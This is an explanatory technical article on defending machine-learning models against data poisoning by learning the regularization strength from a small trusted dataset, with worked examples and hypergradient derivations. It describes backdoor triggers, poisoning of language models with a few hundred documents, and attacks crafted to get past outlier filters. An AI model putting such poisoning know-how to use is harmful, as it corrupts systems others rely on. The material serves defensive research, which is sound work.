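# Learning regularization strength from a small trusted dataset to defend against poisoned training data

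## Poisoned data, regularization and the trusted set

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model makes more errors or behaves in a way the attacker wants. The poisoning fraction is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Many defenses try to find and remove the bad examples. Another approach keeps every example and penalizes large weights during training, which makes the model less sensitive to any few examples. The right strength for that penalty depends on the poisoning fraction, which the defender does not know. The defender can choose the strength that works best on a small set of trusted examples.

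Poisoned data can enter a training set when developers scrape web pages, download open datasets or buy data from vendors (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*). The attacker doesn't need to be rich. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset indexes. The attacker also doesn't always need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

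### Three aims

An indiscriminate attack raises a model's error across ordinary inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this availability poisoning because enough of it makes a model unusable. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" made of long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Poison Fountain, a campaign that started in January 2026, has a similar aim. Its organizers ask website owners to hide links to faulty code, which AI companies' crawlers may collect for training, according to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*.

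A targeted attack causes errors on a few chosen inputs, such as one particular photograph, without changing the model's other behavior. A backdoor is behavior that poisoning adds to a model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the standard example, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a single class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

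NIST notes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in standard metrics such as accuracy, because they degrade those metrics heavily. A model with a targeted flaw or a backdoor looks normal under the same monitoring. Han and colleagues explain that a targeted attack affects a single input, and that clean test data do not contain the backdoor's trigger. A defense that works by monitoring average performance on clean examples is therefore primarily a defense against indiscriminate attacks.

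### Penalties and stability

A defender who tunes a penalty needs three separate datasets. The training set, which may contain poison, determines the model's weights. The trusted set is a small collection of examples that the defender believes are clean and representative. The defender keeps it out of training and uses it to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. The defender uses the test set only to measure the final result.

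Regularization adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Write L(w; D) for the loss of weights w on the training set D. With an L2 penalty, training minimizes

L(w; D) + ½e^λ Σwⱼ²

and with an L1 penalty it minimizes

L(w; D) + e^λ Σ|wⱼ|.

The penalty weight is e^λ, a notation from *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses the exponential because it stays positive for every λ and because people usually search for the penalty weight on a logarithmic scale. A larger λ means stronger regularization, λ = 0 means a penalty weight of 1, and λ = −∞ means no penalty. (Many textbooks write λ for the penalty weight itself.) The L2 penalty grows with the square of each model weight, so it shrinks large weights the most and rarely sets any to exactly zero. The L1 penalty shrinks large and small weights by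 the same amount and sets many of them to zero. People who train neural networks mostly know the L2 penalty as weight decay.

The argument for using a penalty to defend against poisoned data relies on stability. A learning algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes its output. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, defines a strict version, uniform stability, as the largest difference in loss that two models can have on any test point when the algorithm trains them on datasets that differ in one example. An attacker who poisons the data tries to make this kind of difference large with few examples.

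When the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is a global one, adding an L2 penalty with weight e^λ gives it a curvature of at least e^λ in every direction. A poisoned point adds a slope that shifts the minimum. If that slope is never steeper than some number G, the minimum moves by at most G/e^λ, and k such points move it by at most kG/e^λ. When the training loss is an average over n examples, the limit becomes (k/n)·G/e^λ, where k/n is the poisoning fraction. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that L2-regularized learning is uniformly stable, as *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* (2017) recounts, and the usual proofs rely on conditions like convexity and bounded slopes. No single penalty weight suits every attack, because if the poisoning fraction doubles, the weight has to double to preserve the same guarantee.

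To illustrate the effect, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues drew 16 points for each of two classes, trained a logistic regression classifier (a linear model that outputs class probabilities), and added one mislabeled point where it would do the most damage. This point moved the line between the classes far from its clean position when there was no penalty, but only slightly with an L2 penalty of λ = log 20 (about 3). They then moved the mislabeled point around the plane, using 64 clean validation points to choose λ again for each position. The chosen λ was much larger where the mislabeled point had more influence on an unpenalized model.

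The stability argument has weaknesses. L1 regularization does not in general carry the same guarantee, and neural networks are not convex, so the bowl picture does not apply to them directly. Zhao and colleagues report experiments in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error, and in which weight decay did little to counter the effects of mislabeled data. They did not tune the penalty on trusted examples, so it remains unclear whether tuning would have helped, but their results show that merely having a penalty is not enough.

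The limit G/e^λ applies to clean examples as well as poisoned ones, so a heavy penalty also keeps the model from learning all it could from the clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that a fixed λ hurt accuracy in the absence of an attack if it was too high, and left the model vulnerable to attack if it was too low. Other regularizers involve a similar trade-off. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) tested a penalty on the model's gradients, instead of its weights, against backdoors in image classifiers. Strengthening the penalty lowered the attack's success rate but always lowered test performance too.

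### The defender's problem

Since the defender cannot look up the poisoning fraction, the natural move is to measure the damage. Let T be the trusted set. The trusted loss is the trained model's average loss on T, with no penalty term in it. The defender's problem, for an L2 penalty, is to

minimize over λ the trusted loss L(w*; T),

where w* minimizes L(w; D) + ½e^λ Σwⱼ² over w.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective depends on the solution of another optimization. The inner problem is ordinary training on the possibly poisoned set D. The outer problem adjusts only λ, and its solution is the learned penalty. A defender could search for it by training once for each candidate value or by following the slope of the trusted loss through the training process. The second method takes less computation when there are many hyperparameters.

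The trusted examples influence the model only through λ, a single number (or a handful, if each layer of a network gets its own penalty). The procedure doesn't use them to decide which training examples are bad. Because so few numbers have to be chosen, a trusted set can be useful even when it is far too small to train on. A few hundred examples may well be enough to distinguish a good penalty from a bad one, though they are too few to determine the 25,393 weights of even a tiny network.

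The method relies on four assumptions.

1. The trusted set is clean. The attacker has not added examples to it or changed any of its inputs or labels.
2. The trusted set is representative. Its examples resemble the inputs on which the model will have to work.
3. The trusted set stays out of training.
4. The trusted loss responds to the harm the attacker intends. If the attack succeeds, the loss on trusted examples goes up.

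Cleanness and representativeness matter because the defender will accept whatever λ does best on T, including one that does best because of errors in T. Separation from training matters because a weakly penalized model could closely fit trusted examples it had trained on, whatever else it had learned from the poison, so the trusted loss would favor weak penalties. Targeted attacks and backdoors are built to break the last assumption, since a trusted set without the trigger can't reveal the trigger's effect.

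The trusted set does not have to be secret, as long as the attacker cannot alter it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues test the method against an attacker who knows the training data, the model and the trusted set, and uses this knowledge to design the poison. They call such an attacker unrealistic in most cases but useful for finding the worst case.

### Where trusted sets come from

The easiest source of trusted data is a supplier the defender can check. A company that collects most of its data from thousands of strangers' devices may still be able to vouch for a few of those devices. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) mention both this source and periodic recalibration in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, the first version of their study. An operator who recalibrates a system at set times has a reason to gather fresh, checked measurements then, and can keep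 some for the trusted set.

Sometimes neither source exists. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, note that developers increasingly have only untrusted data, such as web scrapes. They must then find a clean subset within it, and human inspection misses many poisoned examples. Han and colleagues report that various defenses assume verified sets of anywhere from 100 to 10,000 examples, and the cost of careful inspection rises in proportion to the set's size. The assumption remains common. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defenses applied after training as relying on a small clean set.

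Ordinary cross-validation is not a reliable way to choose λ when the training data may be poisoned. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the training data into k parts, trains on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, repeats this for each part and picks the λ with the lowest average loss. This requires no extra data, but every part may contain poison because they all come from the same possibly poisoned set. The developer then ends up favoring values of λ whose models predict the attacker's examples well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reject cross-validation here for this reason. A better search over λ would not fix the problem, because the loss would still be measured on possibly poisoned data.

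### An illustration with five points

A model with one weight makes all of this easy to compute. The numbers below are made up for illustration and don't come from an experiment. The model is least squares with an L2 penalty, known as ridge regression, which recent theoretical work on poisoned language models still uses. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) uses it as a model of poisoned fine-tuning, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses it in its analysis of the pretraining stage.

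Fit y = wx by minimizing ½Σ(y − wx)² + ½e^λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σxy / (Σx² + e^λ).

The data appear in the numerator and the penalty only in the denominator, so a penalty can bring w closer to zero but can never change its sign or increase its magnitude. Suppose all four clean training points and every trusted point are at (1, 1). The correct weight is 1, and the trusted loss is ½(1 − w)². The attacker adds one point.

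If that point is (1, 6), then Σxy = 10 and Σx² = 5, so the unpenalized weight is 2, twice what it should be. A penalty weight of 5 doubles the denominator and restores w = 1 exactly, without the defender needing to know which of the five points is false.

If the point is (1, −6), then Σxy = −2 and the unpenalized weight is −0.4, which has the wrong sign. Every increase in the penalty moves w up toward 0 but never past it, so the trusted loss falls from 0.98 toward 0.5 but never below it.

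If the point is (1, −1), then Σxy = 3 and the unpenalized weight is 0.6. The attack has already made the weight too small, and any penalty would shrink it further. The best choice is therefore λ = −∞, which means no penalty, and the damage from the attack remains.

| Poisoned point | w without penalty | Trusted loss without penalty | Best e^λ | Resulting w | Resulting trusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
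| (1, 6) | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −6) | −0.4 | 0.98 | as large as possible | close to 0 | close to 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

A penalty weight of 5 works well against the (1, 6) attack but would be a poor permanent setting, because with the four clean points alone it gives w = 4/9, less than half the correct value. Leave-one-out cross-validation on the five training points also does badly. Under the (1, 6) attack it selects a penalty weight of 5/3, which leaves w at 1.5. Under the (1, −1) attack it selects 4, which lowers w from 0.6 to 1/3, so the developer would have done better without tuning.

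Whether shrinkage repairs the damage, limits it or fails to help therefore depends on which way the attack pushes the weight. If the poisoned point is at (1, p), an attack with p above 1 inflates the weight, and a penalty weight of p − 1 undoes it completely, however large p is. For p between −4 and 1, the attack shrinks the weight without reversing its sign, and no penalty helps. For p below −4, the attack reverses the sign, and a penalty can at best bring w back to zero. In real models, one attack can inflate some weights and reverse others, while a single λ shrinks them all.

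The cap does carry over to larger models. With an L2 penalty on every weight, the defender can always raise λ until the weights are close to zero, so the trusted loss at the best λ is no higher than that of a model with all its weights at zero. This is a modest guarantee, because such a model gives every input the same answer. In the five-point case, its trusted loss is 0.5. An attacker who expects the defender to tune λ would avoid (1, 6), whose effect tuning cancels, and would choose p = −4 or lower, where no penalty can bring the trusted loss below 0.5.

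## Feature selection with a fixed penalty

The learned penalty is partly a response to an earlier, discouraging result. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three penalized linear models that detect malicious PDF files and raised the worst-hit model's error rate about tenfold. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think this result understates how well regularization protects against poisoning, because the penalty weight stayed constant as the amount of poison grew.

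### How a penalty selects features

Feature selection means choosing which input variables a model will use. A malware detector might start from a hundred keyword counts and need only a few dozen of them. Xiao and colleagues studied embedded methods, in which the penalty does the selecting during training. All three of their models fit a linear function f(x) to the labels by minimizing the average squared error plus a penalty. The LASSO uses the L1 penalty and ridge regression uses L2. The elastic net mixes the two:

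e^λ [ρ Σ|wⱼ| + (1 − ρ) ½ Σwⱼ²]

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.5. (They write λ for the penalty weight itself, which is e^λ here.)

The LASSO drops features outright. At the minimum, the slope of the loss along each weight has to balance the slope of the penalty, and the L1 penalty has a slope of e^λ however small the weight is. A feature's weight therefore stays at exactly zero as long as

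|(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) xᵢⱼ| ≤ e^λ.

The left side measures how closely feature j tracks the model's remaining errors. If it exceeds the threshold, the feature gets a nonzero weight. The L2 penalty is flat at zero, so ridge regression has no such threshold and keeps nearly every feature. To select k features with ridge regression, one keeps those with the largest absolute weights. The elastic net has a threshold of ρe^λ and also shrinks the nonzero weights as ridge regression does.

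An attacker can exploit a threshold. Suppose there are 300 training points, and the attacker adds one where some feature equals 1 and the model's error is 1. If the other errors stay the same, the average moves by about 0.003. Fifteen such points move it by nearly 0.05. When a useful feature and a useless one are both near the threshold, a few points may be enough to push the useful one below it and the useless one above it.

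### The attack on PDF malware detection

Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious PDF files from the Contagio malware collection and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. Each feature was the number of times a particular PDF format keyword occurred in a file. They took 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files, capped each count at 20 and divided by 20, so every feature ranged from 0 to 1. The cap also prevents an attacker from gaining unlimited influence on training by repeating a keyword. From the remaining files they drew five pairs of sets, each with 300 training files and 5,000 test files, and averaged the results. They added up to 75 poisoned points to the 300 clean ones, so poisoned points made up as much as 20% of the training data.

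The attacker fixes the label of each poisoned point in advance and then adjusts its features. At each step, the attacker trains the model with the poison included, works out which small change to a poisoned point would most increase the sum of the model's loss on clean data and the penalty term, and makes that change. The penalty weight is a constant, so the attacker designs the poison for a weight that the poison cannot change.

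At 20% poison, the LASSO's test error had risen from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Xiao and colleagues also tried copying random training points and flipping their labels, which did far less damage. Most of the harm therefore came from where the attacker placed the points rather than from their wrong labels.

The selected features changed even more than the error did. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Ludmila Kuncheva had proposed in 2007. If two sets of k features out of d have r features in common, the index is

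(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)).

The index equals 1 for identical sets and 0 when they overlap only as much as expected by chance. Two random sets of 30 features chosen from 114 would share about 8, and sets sharing 20 would score about 0.55. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 and the top 50 features before and after poisoning. The index fell quickly toward zero, especially for the LASSO and the elastic net. Less than 5% poison, about 15 files in a training set of this size, made the LASSO's choice of features almost random.

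They concluded that an attacker can almost arbitrarily control feature selection, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. An index of zero means that the attack scrambled the list of features, not that the attacker could choose which features went on it. Choosing them would take a targeted attack, and this one was indiscriminate. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to evade the detector later.

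Ridge regression resisted poisoning best. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it spreads weight more evenly over more features, so each training point has less influence on the selection. They also explain why the LASSO did badly despite its reputation for robustness. L1 regularization protects against random disturbances by accepting some systematic error (bias) in exchange for less sensitivity to the particular sample (variance). Poisoning, which is not random, pushes the training set in one direction, and a model that relies on few features is more easily influenced by this.

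The attacker also didn't need to see the training data. When Xiao and colleagues designed the poison on separate sets of 300 files from the same sources, the results were not substantially different. The PDF detector evidently had weaknesses common to all samples of its data. However, *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some LASSO problems are, with high probability, safe from attackers who cannot see the data and highly vulnerable to attackers who can. In these problems, each dataset probably has one irrelevant feature that a few poisoned examples could add to the selection, and the attacker has to inspect the data to identify it.

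### Whether the defender retunes

In their 2015 paper, Xiao and colleagues say only that they optimized the penalty for each model by "retaining the best value over the entire regularization path", meaning that they fitted the model with a whole range of penalty weights and kept the best one. They do not state which data they used to judge what was best, or whether they chose again each time they added poison.

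In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) assume that the 2015 experiments used a constant penalty, and they call the resulting view of regularization "overly pessimistic". The best λ rises as the attack gets stronger, so an experiment with a fixed λ doesn't adjust the defense to the attack. To imitate the 2015 setting, they chose λ by cross-validation on clean data and then attacked. The attacks were very effective, whereas a penalty learned on trusted data kept the rise in error much smaller. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2023 and included L1 penalties.

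In the five-point example, a defender who tunes the penalty before the attack sets it to zero, because the unpenalized model already fits the four clean points perfectly. That leaves the model unprotected when the poisoned point at (1, 6) is added. Real data are noisy and usually require some penalty even when they are clean, but tuning on clean data doesn't account for poison added later.

Whether the criticism is fair to the 2015 study depends on what "best" meant. If Xiao and colleagues chose λ once, on clean data, then Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the study correctly. This is the natural reading, because the penalty weight in the attacker's formula is constant. If Xiao and colleagues chose λ again at each level of poison by cross-validation on the poisoned training set, their defender did retune, but judged each λ on corrupted data. It is also possible, though less likely, that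 they kept whichever λ gave the lowest error on clean test files at every level. In that case the error rose tenfold despite nearly ideal tuning, and the criticism would fail for these data.

The results from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make it likely that a retuned penalty would have lowered the 20% error in the PDF experiment, but do not show by how much. They tested their method on pairs of image classes rather than PDFs, and their 2023 study used 5,000 training images, while the PDF study used 300 files. Rerunning the PDF experiment with retuning would settle the question.

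In practice, the ambiguity matters less than how the defender tunes the penalty. Defenders who retune on a trusted set have good reason to discount the 2015 figures, but those who tune once on clean data and then leave the setting alone do not. Defenders can easily end up in the second group. Xiao and colleagues mention spam filters that providers retrain on emails labeled by users, and an online detector of malicious PDFs that asks its users to confirm its verdicts. Such a system can take in new and possibly poisoned data at every update while its penalty stays at a value set years earlier.

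The 2015 result is also still a fair warning to defenders who have no trusted set. They can retune only by cross-validating on data that may be poisoned, which worked badly in the five-point example. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues advised in 2021 that organizations training on untrusted data should regularly adjust their hyperparameters, which is good advice for organizations that have trusted data to tune against.

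The criticism is mostly about test error. It applies less to the finding on feature selection, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw Kuncheva's index fall as poison increased even with a learned penalty.

### Penalties combined with outlier filters

Xiao and colleagues gave their defender no way to remove suspicious points, which probably made the attack look more effective than it otherwise would have. According to *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), the attacks that do the most damage to embedded feature selection are often easy to catch with a very simple outlier detector. To make attacks harder to detect, the paper adds a term to the attacker's objective.

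Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks that get past a broad range of such filters. With 3% poison, they raised the test error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%. They also tested filters combined with a stronger L2 penalty on a linear support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep a margin between its boundary and the training points on either side. The stronger penalty sometimes left the defender worse off.

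Carnerero-Cano and colleagues summarize this as suggesting that more regularization can make outlier detectors less effective. The mechanism is slightly different, because the penalty doesn't affect which points a distance filter removes. The filter removes the points farthest from the center of their class, without using the model's weights. The penalty changes only the model trained on the remaining points. A larger penalty makes that model fit the clean data worse, and its training data still includes the poisoned points that the filter missed.

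The five-point example behaves in a similar way. Suppose a filter removes any point more than 3 units from (1, 1). It catches (1, 6) and (1, −6) but lets (1, −1) through. Without a penalty, this last point lowers the weight from 1 to 0.6. With a penalty weight of 5, the weight would be 0.44 on clean data and falls to 0.3 under the attack. The penalty has done what stability promises, since the poison now moves the weight by only 0.14 instead of 0.4, and yet the final model is further from the truth. The filter had already removed the extreme point that a penalty is good at countering. (The example uses squared error and a single weight, so it illustrates the effect without reproducing the experiment.)

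Regularization can strengthen filters that do depend on the model, so it does not weaken outlier detection in general. A loss-based filter trains a model on all the data and then discards the points that this model fits worst. Koh and colleagues found that a larger penalty can make such a filter more effective. A likely reason is that a weakly penalized model fits the poisoned points closely, so they have a low loss and the filter misses them, while a heavily penalized model cannot fit them as closely.

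Koh and colleagues contrast their result with that of Demontis and colleagues, who found in 2019 that stronger regularization did reduce the damage from poisoning. The 2019 study used no filter and had few training points. With few points, an attacker can easily shift an unpenalized model, and without a filter the attacker can shift it further, so a penalty can help more.

The work on learned penalties differs from that of Koh and colleagues in much the same way, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues decline to compare the two sets of results directly because the threat models differ. Koh's attacker has to craft points that pass a filter, whereas the attacker in the learned-penalty experiments faces no filter and can give poisoned images any valid pixel values, at poisoning fractions up to 35%. Koh and colleagues show what happens when someone raises the penalty, but a defender with a trusted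 set would raise it only if doing so lowered the loss on that set. In the filtered five-point case, that defender would choose no penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left for future work how well a filter and a learned penalty work together on real data.

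## Learning the penalty by differentiating through training

Grid search is the simplest way to choose λ with a trusted set. The defender lists some candidate values, trains a model on the possibly poisoned data with each one, and keeps the λ whose model has the lowest trusted loss. In the five-point example, under the (1, 6) attack, penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 give trusted losses of 0.46, 0.22, 0.06 and 0.41. The defender would pick 10, which is twice the ideal weight but removes almost nine-tenths of the damage. A second, finer grid around 10 would remove most of the remaining damage.

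For a single λ, this is usually enough. The training runs are independent, so they can all run at once, and "no penalty" can be one of the candidates. The defender can also compare models by their error rate, which a gradient method can't use because the error rate changes in jumps. λ also doesn't have to be precise. Pedregosa (2016) tuned one or two hyperparameters on each of three datasets in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient*. Once the tuning loss was within a relative distance of about 0.01 of its minimum, reducing it further made no difference on fresh data.

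The number of training runs becomes a problem when there are more hyperparameters. Trying ten values of one λ takes ten runs. If each layer has its own λ, trying every combination of ten values takes 1,000 runs for a three-layer network and a million for a six-layer one. *Bilevel Learning*, a 2026 survey by Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, describes grid search and random search as effective for fewer than about ten hyperparameters. Gradient methods can handle far more, because one calculation gives the direction in which to adjust all of them.

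### Gradients for many penalties

The hypergradient is the derivative of the loss on the trusted data with respect to a hyperparameter, taken through the training process. Methods for computing it existed long before anyone used it against poisoning, and they used ordinary held-out data for validation.

Larsen, Hansen and colleagues (1996), in *Design and regularization of neural networks*, derived a way to tune L2 penalties by gradient descent on the validation loss. They also tested whether tuning helped enough to justify holding out data for it, using 10,000 simulated datasets of 60 examples each. In 85% to 94% of the datasets, depending on how many examples they held out, a linear model with one tuned penalty predicted better than a model trained on all 60 examples without tuning.

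They saw a danger in giving every weight its own penalty, because one can often choose the penalties so that the validation loss is as low as if the model had trained directly on the validation set. They saw no obvious risk of this with a single penalty. To address the danger, they forbade negative penalties, and writing each penalty as e^λ enforces this automatically. A defender who tunes penalties on a trusted set faces the same danger, which is a good reason to use few λs.

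*Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* (Bengio, 2000) gave a general formula based on the implicit function theorem, derived below. In the abstract of a companion paper, Bengio notes that a single hyperparameter is easy to explore directly, and presents gradients as a way to select many. *Efficient multiple hyperparameter learning for log-linear models* (Do, Foo and Ng, 2007) applied the idea to models that label sequences, where some input features are noisier than others and benefit from their own penalties.

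The number of tuned hyperparameters then grew quickly. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, learned 7,840 separate L2 penalties for a classifier of handwritten digits, one for each pixel-digit pair. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tuned millions of hyperparameters in networks with millions of weights.

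According to Grazzi and colleagues, open-source libraries can now compute hypergradients automatically, and some methods need close to the same amount of computation as ordinary non-convex optimization. Most of the theory still assumes that training has exactly one solution for each setting of the hyperparameters. Neural networks violate this assumption, but people still apply the methods to them, with varying success.

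### Deriving the hypergradient

Write w* for the weights that minimize the training loss with an L2 penalty. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇L(w*; D) + e^λ w* = 0.

If λ changes slightly, w* moves to a new minimum where this equation still holds. The derivative of the left side with respect to λ must therefore also be zero. Let H be the Hessian of L(w; D) at w*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, and let I be the identity matrix. Differentiating gives

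(H + e^λ I) dw*/dλ + e^λ w* = 0,

and so

dw*/dλ = −e^λ (H + e^λ I)⁻¹ w*.

The implicit function theorem says that w* really does vary smoothly with λ, provided that the matrix H + e^λ I is invertible. If the loss is convex, the curvature that the penalty adds guarantees this. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

dL(w*; T)/dλ = −e^λ ∇L(w*; T)ᵀ (H + e^λ I)⁻¹ w*.

Apart from the sign, the last two factors describe how the weights shrink as the penalty grows. The slope ∇L(w*; T) shows whether that shrinkage raises or lowers the loss on trusted examples. If each layer has its own λ, each λ has a similar formula, with only that layer's weights in the final factor.

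With an L1 penalty, weights at exactly zero normally stay there when λ changes slightly, so the calculation uses only the nonzero weights. Grazzi and colleagues report that implicit differentiation remains valid in this form under mild conditions. However, the L1 penalty adds no curvature, so the training loss must have enough curvature itself.

In the five-point example with the poisoned point at (1, 6), the penalty weight is 1 when λ = 0.

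- The trained weight is w = 10/6 = 1.667.
- The curvature of the penalized training loss is 5 + 1 = 6, so dw/dλ = −1.667/6 = −0.278.
- The trusted loss is ½(w − 1)², so its slope is w − 1 = 0.667.
- The hypergradient is 0.667 × (−0.278) = −0.185.

The negative sign means a larger λ would lower the trusted loss. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a step of size 1 raises λ from 0 to 0.185. The penalty weight rises from 1 to 1.20, and the trusted loss falls from 0.222 to 0.187. Further steps bring λ toward log 5, or about 1.61, where the model's fitted weight is exactly 1.

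A defender can check the figure without calculus by training again at λ = 0.01. The trusted loss falls by 0.00185, or 0.185 per unit of λ. Estimating the hypergradient this way takes one extra training run per penalty, so 7,840 penalties would require 7,840 extra runs.

Gradient descent on λ can also stall. When the penalty is tiny or enormous, changing λ hardly affects the model, so the slope is close to zero even when λ is poorly chosen. In the example, a search starting at λ = −7 with a step size of 1 would need more than 2,000 steps to reach the right value. Pedregosa found flat regions at large λ and limited the size of the first step to avoid landing in one.

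Gradient descent would never converge against attacks with no finite best λ, such as (1, −6) and (1, −1). Practical versions therefore confine λ to a range, such as Pedregosa's −12 to 12, and move any value outside it to the nearest endpoint.

### Avoiding the matrix inverse

The formula contains the inverse of a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has weights. For the tiny network with 25,393 weights, the matrix has about 645 million entries and takes 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

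There is no need to compute the inverse. It is enough to find the vector v that solves

(H + e^λ I) v = ∇L(w*; T),

because the hypergradient is then −e^λ vᵀw*. In the five-point example, v is 0.667/6 = 0.111, and multiplying it by −1.667 gives −0.185 again.

The conjugate gradient method improves an estimate of v in rounds. Each round multiplies the matrix by one vector and uses the result to correct v in a direction that doesn't undo earlier corrections. The method doesn't require computing the full matrix, because the product Hv equals the gradient of the number vᵀ∇L(w; D) with v held constant. Standard software can compute that gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary training gradients.

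The number of rounds grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A penalty reduces this ratio. If the curvatures of the training loss range from 0.001 to 100, a penalty weight of 1 reduces the ratio from 100,000 to about 101, and the number of rounds would fall by a factor of about thirty. Tuning in this way therefore takes less computation for heavily penalized models.

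The same v works for every hyperparameter, so adding a penalty for each layer hardly increases the computation. However, the derivation assumes a slope of exactly zero, so the defender has to train the model to convergence before each update of λ.

Pedregosa relaxed this requirement. The method updates λ using rough solutions for both w* and v at first, then computes them more accurately as it goes on. If the permitted errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the losses are smooth enough, λ converges to a point where the hypergradient is zero or to the edge of its range. Each new training run can start from the previous weights, which saves more time.

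Pedregosa compared this method with a ten-value grid, random search and Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose what to try next. The approximate gradients reached a low loss on fresh data fastest on two of the three datasets, even with so few hyperparameters, so a grid is not always the quickest way to choose one λ. But Pedregosa's grid covered penalty weights from e⁻¹² to e¹², with neighboring values a factor of about 14 apart. Someone with a rough idea of the right penalty could use a much better grid.

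### Differentiating the training steps

People often stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum, and a network has many minima anyway. It then makes more sense to differentiate the training steps themselves. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(∇L(wₜ; D) + e^λ wₜ).

λ affects wₜ₊₁ directly through the penalty and indirectly through wₜ. Computing the hypergradient requires adding up these effects over all K steps. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to do this.

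Reverse mode works backward from the trained model, just as backpropagation works backward through the layers of a network:

1. Train for K steps and store the weights from every step.
2. Compute the slope of the trusted loss at the final weights and call it a. Set a running total to zero.
3. Go back one step, to weights wₜ. Subtract ηe^λ aᵀwₜ from the total, which accounts for the direct effect of λ on that step.
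4. Replace a with a − η(H + e^λ I)a, where H is now the Hessian at wₜ. The new a measures how much a change in wₜ would have affected the final trusted loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pass has covered the first training step. The total is the hypergradient.

In the five-point example at λ = 0, suppose training starts at w = 0 and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of the training loss at w = 0 is −10, so the first step moves w to 1. The slope at w = 1 is −4, so the second step moves w to 1.4. The slope of the trusted loss at w = 1.4 is 0.4, so a = 0.4.

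The step back to w = 1 brings the total to −0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.04 and a to 0.4 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.4 = 0.16. The step back to w = 0 adds nothing to the total, since the penalty's gradient is zero there. The truncated hypergradient is therefore −0.04, which has the right sign but less than a quarter of the magnitude of the exact value, −0.185.

More steps soon correct this:

| Training steps | w | Hypergradient |
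|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 1.56 | −0.101 |
| 5 | 1.65 | −0.165 |
| 10 | 1.666 | −0.185 |
| Exact solution | 1.667 | −0.185 |

Grazzi and colleagues give a general bound on the error of (c₁K + c₂)rᴷ, where r is less than 1, for training losses that are smooth and strongly convex (curved upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere). The factor rᴷ shrinks very quickly, but the extra factor of K, which the implicit formula doesn't have, delays convergence somewhat. Applying the implicit formula at w = 1.4, as though training had finished there, gives −0.093, which is also too small but closer.

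Truncating training can even give the hypergradient the wrong sign. With a learning rate of 0.05, w reaches only 0.85 after two steps. Since this is below the correct weight of 1, the truncated hypergradient is slightly positive, about 0.004, and gradient descent would lower λ. That is the wrong direction for a model that will later train to convergence, where w reaches 1.667, although it suits a model that will train for only two steps, because stopping early has already kept the weight small. A defender who truncates training to save time should therefore train fully at the chosen λ, and at a few values around it, and compare the trusted losses.

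Reverse mode takes time proportional to K times the number of weights, however many hyperparameters there are. Its drawback is that it stores the weights from every step. For the network with 25,393 weights, this takes about 100 kilobytes of memory per step, or 100 megabytes for 1,000 steps. A model with a gigabyte of weights and tens of thousands of steps would need tens of terabytes.

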